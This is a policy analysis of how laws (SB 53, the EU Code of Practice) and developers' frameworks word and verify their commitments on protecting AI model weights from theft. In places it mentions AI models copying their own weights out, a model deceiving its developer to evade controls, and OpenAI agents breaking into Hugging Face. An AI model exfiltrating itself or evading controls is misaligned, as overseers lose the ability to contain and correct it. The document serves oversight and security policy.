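The glossary gives no such figures for insiders. Its definition covers senior managers, disgruntled employees, spies who have infiltrated the company, AI models that try to copy themselves out, and accidental leaks. No single test could represent all of these. The goal must cover states only if the provider counts them among the "other expected threat actors", so a provider can leave out a foreign intelligence service by saying it doesn't expect an attack from one.

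A Security Goal also names the attackers that security is "intended" to protect against. On its own, the goal states only an intention, so a theft wouldn't prove it false. But the provider must also file a Model Report with the AI Office for each model, explaining how its safeguards meet the goal and how far they align with standards or guidance. The Code gives RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* as an example of such guidance.

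### The list of measures, and the room to deviate

Appendix 4 of the Code lists security measures in five groups: general security, protection of stored weights, control of the software and people with access to weights in use, protection against insider threats, and assurance that the measures work. Each entry pairs an objective with a measure.

| Objective | Listed measure |
| --- | --- |
| Accountability over all copies of stored weights | A secure internal registry of every device and location that holds them |
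| Preventing copying to unmanaged devices | Access management on all devices that store weights, with alerts |
| Preventing access in transport and at rest | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys on a dedicated security chip |
| Preventing access during temporary storage | Decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that doesn't persist |
| Preventing access during use | Confidential computing, in which hardware isolates the running model |
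| Preventing physical access | Entry to data centres for required staff only, with regular inspections |

Under other entries, providers should authorise only the people and software that need access, and check those permissions at least every six months. They should also run background checks on employees and contractors who might obtain the weights. The assurance group includes outside reviews, test attacks and periodic tests of staff integrity.

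Measure 6.2 allows a signatory to depart from a measure listed in the appendix, for example because of its "organisational context and digital infrastructure", but the signatory must then put in place an alternative that achieves the same objective. A missing registry therefore doesn't prove a breach. The AI Office would have to show that the substitute fails to achieve accountability over all copies. If deviations weren't allowed, most of the appendix would be on step 2 of the grid, where an auditor can refute a claim by finding one item missing.

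How hard it is to show that a provider has missed an objective depends on the objective. For accountability, one copy that the provider can't account for would be enough. For "prevention of unauthorised copying", only a successful copy, in a theft or a test, would show that the provider has missed it. Other objectives are phrased as "reduction of the risk", such as the risk from insiders or malware, and almost any substitute measure reduces those risks somewhat.

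The listed measures are also qualified. The Code asks for weights to be "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate", so "as appropriate" weakens "always". Confidential computing is also required "as appropriate", and the outside reviews apply if the provider's own expertise is inadequate. Signatories may also phase in the measures as their models become more capable. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, whether through best practice or something better. A regulator can use that definition to compare a provider with its peers, but it doesn't set a threshold at which an observer could declare a breach.

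The second draft of the Code, from December 2024, would have been easier to check because it attached key performance indicators to its measures, to show whether a signatory was carrying them out. The third draft, from March 2025, dropped the indicators, and the Commission presented it as a more streamlined text. The final Code keeps a few numbers, such as the 256-bit encryption and the six-monthly access check. The rest relies on a rule that everyone should interpret the commitments in light of their purpose, which suits a fast-moving field but gives an auditor less to measure.

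### What the public sees and what the AI Office sees

Signatories to the EU Code give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of approving it internally. They deliver the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and may redact it only where national security law requires. The report must contain the Security Goal, all the security measures in place, an explanation of how they meet the goal, and a justification for every deviation from Appendix 4.

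The public gets much less, because Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish only a summary of the framework and the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything whose publication would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Model Report summary must include a high-level description of the security measures. Signatories need not publish anything for a model that is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.

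SB 53 is stricter than the Code on one point. It requires developers to describe their redactions and give reasons for them, and Measure 10.2 of the Code does not. A reader of a summary published under the Code therefore can't tell whether a missing detail was removed for security or never existed.

The EU regulator has better access than the Californian one because it holds the full text without having to open an investigation. Article 101 of the AI Act also lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The Code has no equivalent to California's ban on false public statements.

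Even if a developer describes its security in full, someone has to search for copies of the weights to learn whether its registry of copies is complete. The AI Office needs skilled people just to question the documents well. In a statement accompanying the Code, the chairs who drafted its safety chapter backed a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also judged existing whistleblower protections too limited and asked the office to open a dedicated channel for AI disclosures.

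### When a theft has to be reported

Theft of a model's weights is the clearest evidence against a claim that they are secure, but SB 53 often doesn't require developers to report it. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. In AGORA's copy of the act, unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

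Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a developer's newest model in March, and the developer discovers the theft in April. Nobody has been hurt, so the developer has nothing to report under that clause. A year later, a man uses the stolen copy to plan a poisoning, and three people fall ill. The theft may now qualify, but to know this the developer would have to learn that the poisoner used an AI model, that it was this model, and that he ran the stolen copy. Running the stolen copy leaves no trace in the developer's logs.

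The other three kinds of critical safety incident don't cover a person stealing weights when no harm results. One requires actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and another requires loss of control that causes death or injury. The third requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. That could include a model that copies its own weights out of the developer's systems, even if nobody is injured.

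The act's whistleblower chapter defines the term more widely, and there a theft of weights also counts if it leads to loss of or damage to property. The chapter uses the term only to identify which employees have extra protection, so the wider definition creates no duty to report.

A developer can't always lawfully stay silent about a theft of its weights. If it knows of one and then announces that its weights have never left its control, it has made a false statement, and the Attorney General could act on it. A developer that had made no such claim could say nothing. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the public will get a yearly report that anonymises and combines the incidents.

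The EU Code requires signatories to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes exfiltration of weights, whether or not anyone is injured. They must send an initial report within five days of becoming aware that their model was involved, even if they only suspect the connection "with reasonable likelihood". They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

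| | SB 53 | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of weights that has injured nobody | No duty to report | Report as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 5 days from awareness |
| Content of the report | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Dates, harm, chain of events, response, then a root cause analysis |
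| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| What the public learns | Anonymised yearly totals | Nothing that the Code requires |

The EU rule has a weaker legal footing than this comparison suggests. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results, such as a death or serious harm to property, and that "property" here seems to mean physical objects. On that reading, a theft of weights wouldn't count. The Commission's guidelines and the Code both extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court. The act also applies most clearly to models on the EU market, so a provider could argue that it needn't report the theft of a model it uses only internally. OpenAI reported its agents'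 break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office, but not an earlier incident involving the software registry RubyGems.

For California, LawAI recommends making any theft of unreleased weights reportable, whether or not harm results. It warns that under the current text, "a foreign state stealing model weights" will often go unreported. It also proposes requiring developers to keep reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, because requiring reports only of discovered incidents rewards developers for not looking. Finally, it would let the Office of Emergency Services compel records and testimony and examine a developer's systems with outside experts. The power to examine systems matters most for checking statements about controls, because it would let people outside the company inspect how the weights are stored.

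### New York and Illinois

Other states have followed California's model. New York enacted its RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought the act "neatly into alignment with California", according to *The New Frontier*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Before the amendment, the clearest difference was the deadline for reporting incidents. MultiState's comparison of the two bills, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, gave New York's deadline as 72 hours and California's as 15 days. A shorter deadline doesn't help with weight theft if the theft isn't a reportable incident.

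Illinois's SB 315 makes the larger change by requiring yearly audits from 2028. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. Those audits would have begun in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law only requires developers to describe how they approach using third parties.

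An outside auditor can examine a company's systems and records, but can't test a promise as vague as "appropriate measures". Illinois's audits will therefore reveal most about the developers with the most precise frameworks. Unless the state also asks for detail, those developers will run the greatest risk of failing.

### How much detail the law should demand

Two policy reports from autumn 2026 address this question. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that early choices, including how detailed frameworks should be, will shape California's handling of AI risk for years. It describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Two people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and a third has joined the Office of Emergency Services,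 which receives the incident reports.

For weight security, that account overstates how much verification the statute provides. The state receives summaries of the risk assessments that developers choose to make of their internal use of models, and reports of incidents that meet a high threshold. It doesn't routinely receive the unredacted security section of any framework, and the act gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a server. Verification will have to come from the Attorney General's general powers or from new laws.

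*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". This is a good argument against writing a particular encryption method into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring detail, because some detailed requirements would not go out of date when the technology changed. For example, a law could let developers choose all their own safeguards and still require them to state which attackers they plan for, which copies of the weights their promises cover and when each safeguard will be in place.

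California may go further. Governor Newsom's recommendations of 18 November 2026 would have the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, and would require independent testing and verification at every stage of a model's development. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that these standards are still proposals for legislation. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Newsom has also ordered agencies to speed up two recently signed laws, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors.

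OpenAI has also asked for SB 53 to be strengthened. Its August request, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, includes better cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The stated purpose is to stop models from getting around internal controls. This would help against a model that tries to copy itself out, but the request was not written with human thieves in mind.

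## Weight-security wording in the voluntary frameworks

Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies how precise a developer's public statements about weight security must be. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each revised their voluntary frameworks, making some weight-security promises easier to check and others harder.

The step numbers below refer to the four-step grid, which runs from statements the public could show to be false (step 1) to statements nobody could show to be false (step 4). None of the three companies rates its own wording this way, so each placement is an interpretation the company might dispute.

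### Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard in version 2.2

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic tied its security requirements to what its models could do. The ASL-3 Security Standard applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company promised not to deploy or store such a model until it met the standard, though it could rely on interim measures if it couldn't comply at once.

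To meet the standard, as METR quotes it, Anthropic had to show that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covered hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. By implication, it also excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically with new methods of attack.

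The list of attackers makes this outcome statement easier to check, but Anthropic didn't define "highly" or "most", so it could have called one successful attack an exception. The clause belongs on step 3 because Anthropic didn't say in advance which test results would count as failure.

Anthropic's wording on insiders is harder to test. It covered employees but excluded sophisticated insiders. Stealing a copy of the weights takes some sophistication, so if an engineer had done it, Anthropic could have argued that the thief was never covered.

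Anthropic explains in the change log of its current policy why it widened the exclusion in May 2025, a change that critics disputed. It expected weapons misuse to come from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and thought a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats all of a model's refusals) was more likely than theft to make that possible. It also judged that the few employees who might be capable of stealing a model didn't significantly affect the risk. But one employee who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model, so the reasoning depends on such a leak being very unlikely.

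The standard also set four criteria:

- **Threat modelling.** Anthropic had to map attackers, assets and routes of attack, for example with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.
- **Security frameworks.** It had to align with industry standards and extend them "as needed".
- **Audits.** It had to "develop plans" to audit its security and report the findings to management. It expected these plans to include independent checks, a sampling audit of whether controls worked, and periodic tests by renowned attack specialists.
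- **Third-party environments.** It had to document how all relevant models would meet the other criteria, even on a partner's systems.

These are process statements on step 2, since staff or an auditor could find that a plan or document didn't exist. The third-party criterion is the most useful, because copies held by a cloud partner are easy to leave out of a promise, and a single undocumented partner would have broken this commitment. The audit criterion is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic committed to planning audits but only described what it "expected" them to cover.

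Under the security-frameworks criterion, the standard mentions some controls, including encryption and access management, but only as things Anthropic expected its security to include. Anthropic had moved away from fixed lists of controls in October 2024, when version 2.0 replaced specific safeguards with overall standards so that it could adapt more easily. It published its non-binding list of planned controls at the same time. Anthropic said many of these were already in place but didn't identify which, so a reader couldn't tell existing controls from planned ones.

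Anthropic also described the same standard inconsistently. The summary of version 2.2 mentions protection against "non-state attackers", while the standard itself also covered some state programmes. A successful untargeted attack by a state would therefore have been a failure under the standard but not under the summary's description. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's report on implementing the standard, states in its abstract only that the standard "aims to" prevent misuse, partly by protecting weights from theft.

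### What Anthropic changed in version 3

Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The table compares version 2.2 with the current version, 3.4.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models that help novices make weapons | ASL-3 Security Standard, with a list of attackers and four criteria | "Maintain or improve on" ASL-3 protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls" |
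| Copies on a partner's systems | Document how they meet the standard | No equivalent clause |
| Theft by states | ASL-4 Security Standard, at minimum, for models that dramatically speed up AI progress | Security roughly at RAND's SL4, as a recommendation to the industry |
| Insiders | Sophisticated and state-controlled insiders out of scope | Company: logs that AI searches for worrying behaviour by insiders. Industry: protection even against insiders with the most access, including the chief executive |
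| Security beyond ASL-3 | Define it before training or deploying a model that needs it | Research projects and other goals in a roadmap |

Anthropic kept ASL-3 as a minimum. It says specifics may change but promises to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time". An employee who knew the controls of May 2025 could refute this by showing that one had been removed and not replaced, which puts the promise on step 2. If Anthropic had replaced the control, the employee would also have to show that the substitute was less robust, and the policy has no measure of robustness.

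The details of the floor are now hard to find. Version 3.4 omits the list of attackers and the four criteria, and the words "ASL-3 protections" link to a May 2025 announcement. Anthropic doesn't state whether the old exclusions for insiders still apply. It explains in an appendix that it now uses the ASL labels only for safeguards on existing models, because a fixed list of controls for future models proved "overly rigid".

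Anthropic moved its more ambitious security work to a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. For models that could automate AI research, the company's column in the policy's table states that "we will" complete "moonshot" security research projects. It also states that Anthropic will keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats. A footnote explains that the column only summarises commitments made elsewhere. These two come from the roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments" but public goals against which it will grade its own progress. A reader who saw only the table would therefore think the promises firmer than they are.

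Anthropic's roadmap goals differ in how much they commit the company to. One critical activity without logs would show that Anthropic hadn't reached the logging goal, and its staff could detect the gap. The research projects are meant to explore ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers, so Anthropic could complete them all without making the weights any safer. On 2 April 2026, it announced that it had launched the projects and had replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals.

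Anthropic promises to keep old roadmaps online, so the public can see when it lowers a goal. It also says it will "strive to avoid" lowering goals simply because it can't meet them. A lowered goal wouldn't show that this statement was false, because "strive" commits Anthropic only to trying.

The current policy leaves most of the detail to Risk Reports, which Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months. Anyone could see that a report was missing, so that promise is on step 1. Under the policy, Anthropic will either keep to a report's description of a safeguard or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Suppose Anthropic reports that two people approve every export of weights, then later drops the rule. If the next report doesn't mention the change, an employee who knew of it could show that Anthropic had broken the policy, unless the company argued that the change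 wasn't noteworthy.

In version 3.4, Anthropic reduced the number of people who could make that comparison. It used to promise fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some sensitive information needs tighter control as the company grows. Limiting who knows the details is a normal security measure, but it leaves fewer people able to notice a false statement. The same version requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public report, so outsiders can at least see where text is missing.

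Anthropic kept the weight-security clauses in the policy's main table the same from version 3.0 to version 3.4 but changed when two of them apply. In version 3.0, the row on novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, it has covered models that can stand in for scarce human experts, where the damage could be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The newer wording requires a more capable model but less potential damage, so it is hard to tell whether the clause now applies sooner or later.

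Anthropic also revised the threshold for automated AI research, in versions 3.1 and 3.4. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

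### Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic said it had implemented ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, but that higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. It said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

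Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one developer paused to strengthen its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore makes some of its commitments depend on what its rivals do. For instance, if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match a model able to automate AI research, it would delay its own work until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained. This commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead, and outsiders can't observe what Anthropic believes.

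RAND was describing the difficulty of SL5, so the quotation doesn't show that a single company couldn't reach SL4, the level Anthropic recommends to the industry. Anthropic may have good reasons to think a single company couldn't, such as the burden on its research, but the announcement doesn't estimate that burden.

Separating plans from recommendations made the policy more candid. Version 2.2 promised an ASL-4 standard that Anthropic had not yet defined, which made the promise easy to keep. Readers of version 3.4 can see the gap between what Anthropic thinks is necessary and what it commits to do. But Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a model until its security reaches a fixed standard, which removes the consequence for failing to close that gap.

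### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI ties its controls to two thresholds in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025. A High model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and a Critical model creates a new kind of risk. In the passages METR quotes, OpenAI requires High models to have "appropriate security controls as they are developed", but requires other safeguards only before deployment. An employee could refute the claim about timing by finding a High model in training with no security controls. Step 4 covers whether the controls were "appropriate".

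OpenAI then lists six practices that it will require for High models:

- security threat modelling and risk management
- defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection
- access management
- secure development and supply chain
- operational security
- auditing and transparency

METR reproduces these practices as headings, without the detail under them. As headings, they belong on step 2, because an auditor could find that a practice was missing. But the test is easy to pass, since a company that kept a list of people with passwords would have some access management even if 2,000 people were on the list.

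The quoted passages don't name any attackers, so it's unclear whether they cover insiders, criminal gangs or foreign states. OpenAI mentions only the "unique threats posed by frontier AI technologies". If somebody stole a High model's weights, a reader couldn't tell from this wording whether OpenAI had undertaken to prevent that kind of theft. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard was more precise about which attackers it covered.

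For Critical models, OpenAI requires "additional safeguards (safety and security controls)" during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An employee could check whether the safeguards are additional, because OpenAI would break the rule if it guarded a Critical model exactly as it guards a High one. The quoted text doesn't specify these controls. OpenAI explained this by saying that it had no Critical models at the time and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It's reasonable not to specify controls for a distant risk, but security takes time to build, and a developer that decides what it needs only when a dangerous model is near may not have it ready.

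OpenAI wrote that it "expects" to update the framework before reaching the Critical level, so failing to do so would not make the sentence false. If OpenAI had written that it "will" update the framework by then, the public could compare the date of the new text with the date on which OpenAI declared its first Critical model.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has published the rewritten framework it announced in August 2026, so the wording quoted here may no longer be current.

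Version 2 was more specific than the 2023 beta framework, in which OpenAI promised security "appropriately tailored" to the level of risk. The six practices give an auditor a list to work from, though they are broad.

### Google DeepMind's security levels are recommendations

In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind names a security level for each dangerous capability. It describes each level as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply", which is a recommendation to the field rather than a promise about Google's own security. Google adds that its own security "may commonly exceed" these levels, a statement that would be true whether its security was above or below them.

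Google also uses the levels in a rule about its own models, but the rule allows exceptions. When a model reaches one of the thresholds, Google treats the risk from further development or deployment as acceptable only if the weights have the recommended level of protection, "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". One possible basis Google gives for that assessment is that the security matches that of similar models. Google may also proceed if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

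Suppose a Google model passed the threshold for cyberattacks while its weights had only SL1 protection. Google could still go ahead if it judged that rivals protected similar models no better. Skipping that assessment would break the rule on step 2, and an employee could show the omission. But the rule treats Google's judgement as sufficient, so nobody could show that the security itself was inadequate. Outsiders also couldn't check the comparison, since they can't see how well rivals protect their weights.

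In a footnote, Google aligns its levels with RAND's goals and principles but expressly not with the concrete measures in RAND's benchmarks, which further weakens the link to RAND. If an auditor found that Google lacked a measure from RAND's SL3 list, that would not show that Google had missed its own "Security Level 3". Google defends this by quoting RAND's caution that the benchmarks are not a compliance regime, but the benchmarks are the part of the scale that an auditor can check most easily.

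Google gives a reason for each level. The table sets them beside the levels in version 3.0 of September 2025.

| What the model can do | Level in 3.0 | Level in 3.1 | Google's reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help attackers with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2 | 2+ | A leak could be highly damaging, but these attackers are unlikely to be able to steal weights at the level of RAND's OC3 |
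| Greatly assist high-impact cyberattacks | 2 | 2+ | States may want the model, but automated defences and social adaptation mean that higher security is probably not worth its cost to innovation |
| Manipulate people on a large scale | 2 | 2+ | Harm develops more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Substantially speed up AI progress | 3 | 3 | Theft could have lasting effects, but the speed-up comes from whole systems and not from the weights alone |
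| Fully automate a team of AI researchers | 4 | 4 | Thieves with enough computing power could quickly reach far more dangerous capabilities |

In version 3.1, Google raised the three misuse levels from 2 to 2+ but kept its reasons almost word for word. Its reason for the weapons level is that the most likely users of a stolen model couldn't mount an OC3 attack, which supports SL2, the old level, better than 2+. Google could have argued that a well-resourced gang could steal the weights and sell them to less capable people, but it states only that the new level is meant to protect against non-state actors and insiders.

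Google also argues that its recommendations will have "limited social utility" unless the whole field follows them. This is true of some risks, because guarding one model does little if thieves can steal an equally capable one from a rival, but it is less true when the developer's model is the most capable in the world. The argument is relevant to how much security Google should have, but it doesn't justify being vague about the security it already has.

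### What Google changed between versions 3.0 and 3.1

Version 3.0 recommended Security Level 2 for misuse risks and gave a general list of possible measures, such as authentication and secure storage. The new Security Level 2+ in Version 3.1 names insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers and gives more concrete examples, including background checks for staff with sensitive access, a team dedicated to insider risk, tests that imitate well-resourced attackers, and a response team on duty around the clock. These examples all follow the words "may include, for example", so the list is useful as an illustration of good practice, but as a statement about Google it belongs on step 4.

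Google also tightened the condition for accepting a model's risk. Version 3.0 introduced its criteria with "if, for example", which left room for unstated ones, and version 3.1 drops "for example". Version 3.1 also extends Google's security goal from theft of weights to unauthorised modification of them.

Other edits made the framework looser:

- In version 3.0, Google promised to update the framework at least once a year, and in version 3.1 to review it. The public can see whether an update has appeared, but only people inside Google can see whether a review took place. The promise moved from step 1 to step 2.
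- Google added that it may base a finding of adequate security on "mitigations already in place". It could therefore reach a new threshold and change nothing.
- It added that it may choose the specific safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold, because it can't always anticipate what future models will need.
- It introduced lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but less severe risks, and didn't assign them a security level. For these models, only Google's own judgement of adequacy remains.

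The lower thresholds are still an improvement in one respect, because Google previously had no stated security process for models at that level of risk.

### The most and least specific clauses

The table takes two clauses about Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's own security from the versions discussed above. It leaves out recommendations to the industry and any list of measures that a developer "may" use.

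| Framework | Clause | What would show it false | Who could see that | Step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic 3.4, most specific | Keep safeguards as a Risk Report describes them, or report noteworthy changes | A safeguard lapses and no later report mentions it | Employees who know the safeguard, or an auditor | 2 |
| Anthropic 3.4, least specific | ASL-3 includes "a number of noteworthy security controls" | Nothing, short of having almost no controls | Nobody in practice | 4 |
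| OpenAI 2, most specific | Require auditing and access management for High models | A High model whose security nobody has audited | Security staff or an auditor | 2 |
| OpenAI 2, least specific | Its approach "integrates industry best practices with OpenAI-specific innovations" | Nothing | Nobody | 4 |
| Google 3.1, most specific | Its infrastructure "is subject to penetration testing" (attacks by hired or in-house testers) | No such tests take place | Security staff or the testers | 2 |
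| Google 3.1, least specific | "We implement state-of-the-art security mitigations" | Nothing, until somebody defines the state of the art | Nobody | 4 |

Even the most specific clauses leave much unspecified. Google gives no frequency for its penetration tests and doesn't promise that they cover the systems holding model weights, so one test of an unrelated server every few years would satisfy the wording. None of the six clauses mentions encryption, the number of people with access, or how many copies of the weights exist.

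Anthropic describes weight security in most detail in its October 2024 list, and Google does so in its examples for Security Level 2+. Both companies evidently thought they could describe concrete controls publicly without endangering their weights. But neither company claims in these passages that all the controls are in place.

### More precise wording in other voluntary frameworks

Some other developers make firmer statements in the versions that METR collected in December 2025. Amazon reports that, for models developed on its cloud service, it stores model data and intermediate versions under AES-256 encryption, a widely used public standard. It says engineers must log in with a hardware token from a company-managed device before they can reach any model. These are control statements on step 2. A single unencrypted copy, or a single engineer who got in with only a password, would prove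 one of them false. The statements leave out any model that Amazon develops outside its cloud service.

Microsoft says its high-risk models get security that protects against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", and it lists "Model weights are encrypted" as one example of its requirements.

xAI makes the boldest claim of the group. It states that its security is "sufficient to prevent" a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information. There is no "likely" in the sentence, so a single theft by a criminal gang would refute it. That puts it on step 3, but it is also stronger than RAND's definition of SL3, which only requires that defences can probably stop such attackers. xAI describes the standards behind the claim as "appropriate", so a reader can't tell what supports it.

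Meta says it restricts access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts and adds protections against hacking "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". An auditor could count the people with access, though Meta doesn't define "small". The commitment to protect against hacking is much harder to test because it covers only measures that are feasible and practicable. If Meta left out a safeguard and lost its weights as a result, it could reply that the safeguard would have cost too much.

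## Weight-security wording in documents written for SB 53 and the EU Code

A developer that is legally required to comply with its own framework has a reason to work out exactly which controls it has, and also a reason to promise less. OpenAI has become more specific. Its compliance document names particular safeguards, while the passages METR quotes from its voluntary framework give only broad practices. xAI has promised less, withdrawing the strongest outcome statement in the group six months after SB 53 took effect. Both companies now list controls and outside standards, but neither claims that these would stop a particular kind of attacker.

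SB 53 may not be the only cause. OpenAI and xAI also had the EU Code in mind, and developers were already revising their frameworks before either text existed.

### OpenAI's two pages on security

Two of the twenty pages in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework cover security. They describe a company-wide programme "aligned with" ISO 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, and with three related standards on cloud services and privacy. The programme is supported by SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an independent auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months.

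"Aligned with" is a weak claim, since a programme can be aligned with a standard and still miss some of its requirements. Later in the chapter, OpenAI lists ISO 27001 certification, which can be checked because a certifying body either has issued a certificate or hasn't. But the certificate may not cover the systems that hold OpenAI's weights, since a company chooses which parts of its business to certify and OpenAI doesn't state whether those systems are included. ISO 27001 and SOC 2 also don't specify what kind of attacker the defences must stop.

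OpenAI introduces its safeguards as "a non-exhaustive list" of appropriate mitigations. People can test most of the list, though not whether the mitigations are "appropriate", because OpenAI writes that it "includes" these safeguards and describes them as current practice. In *Silent Revision*, an Oxford study of how developers revise their frameworks, Zhu (2026) similarly holds that a developer that writes "including" commits itself to every item it names, even if the list is open-ended, while an item that follows "for example" or "e.g." is only an illustration.

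OpenAI states that it encrypts weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously and controls access to them. Finding an unencrypted copy in storage would show the statement about encryption to be false. The access controls are harder to check because OpenAI lists multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logs after "e.g.", which makes them only examples. Multi-party approval is the safeguard that matters most against insiders, but the statement might still be true if one person could export the weights alone. Most readers will assume that OpenAI uses all three controls, and a court might find the sentence misleading if it doesn't. OpenAI could have removed the ambiguity by leaving out "e.g."

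OpenAI also says that it restricts access to weights through software interfaces to authorised staff, regularly reviews the controls on this access, and limits its rate. A rate limit slows down a thief, but OpenAI doesn't give the rate. It adds that the granting of access "may be monitored and logged", which would be true even if OpenAI logged nothing.

To guard against insiders, OpenAI states that it screens and trains employees and contractors and watches for unusual activity. It also says it runs models in isolated environments with outgoing connections restricted "by default", a wording that allows exceptions and sets no limit on them. Insiders are the only attackers the chapter mentions, so a theft by a criminal group, corporate spy or state wouldn't clearly contradict any sentence in it. OpenAI writes that independent assessments "validate effectiveness", but doesn't say against which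 attackers.

The company also promises incident response "27/7/365", presumably a slip for 24 hours a day. It must by law comply with the document that contains this promise.

The encryption clause appears under the heading "Protection of unreleased model weights". OpenAI took the ambiguous word "unreleased" from California's SB 53 without defining it, so a reader can't tell whether the clause covers a model that customers already use through an app. If it covers only models that haven't launched, an unencrypted copy of a launched model wouldn't prove the clause false.

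OpenAI's four headings follow four of the five groups of measures in the EU Code's appendix, but its wording is looser than the appendix's on most points.

| Subject | Measure in the Code's appendix | OpenAI's public wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of weights | Registry of every device and location that holds them | No mention |
| Encryption in storage and transit | At least 256-bit security, with keys on a dedicated chip | "Encryption (at rest and in transit)", with no strength given |
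| Weights in use | Hardware that isolates the running model | Sandboxed execution, with no mention of hardware isolation |
| Access permissions | Check at least every six months | "Regular review" |
| Staff | Background checks on people who might obtain weights | Staff "are screened" |
| Data centres | Entry for required staff only, with regular inspections | "Access controls and inspections" |

OpenAI may have implemented every measure in the middle column. It must describe its actual measures to the AI Office in its Model Reports and justify any departure from the appendix. But the public text would still be true if OpenAI kept no registry of copies.

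The framework does not guarantee that the public would hear about a theft of the weights. OpenAI writes that it will analyse whether it has a duty to report an incident, or whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". A separate cybersecurity plan "may cover" some reportable incidents.

### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. In the announcement, Anthropic said the document covers how it protects model weights. The company also said SB 53 would stop developers' commitments from being "abandoned quietly later" as models improved or competition grew.

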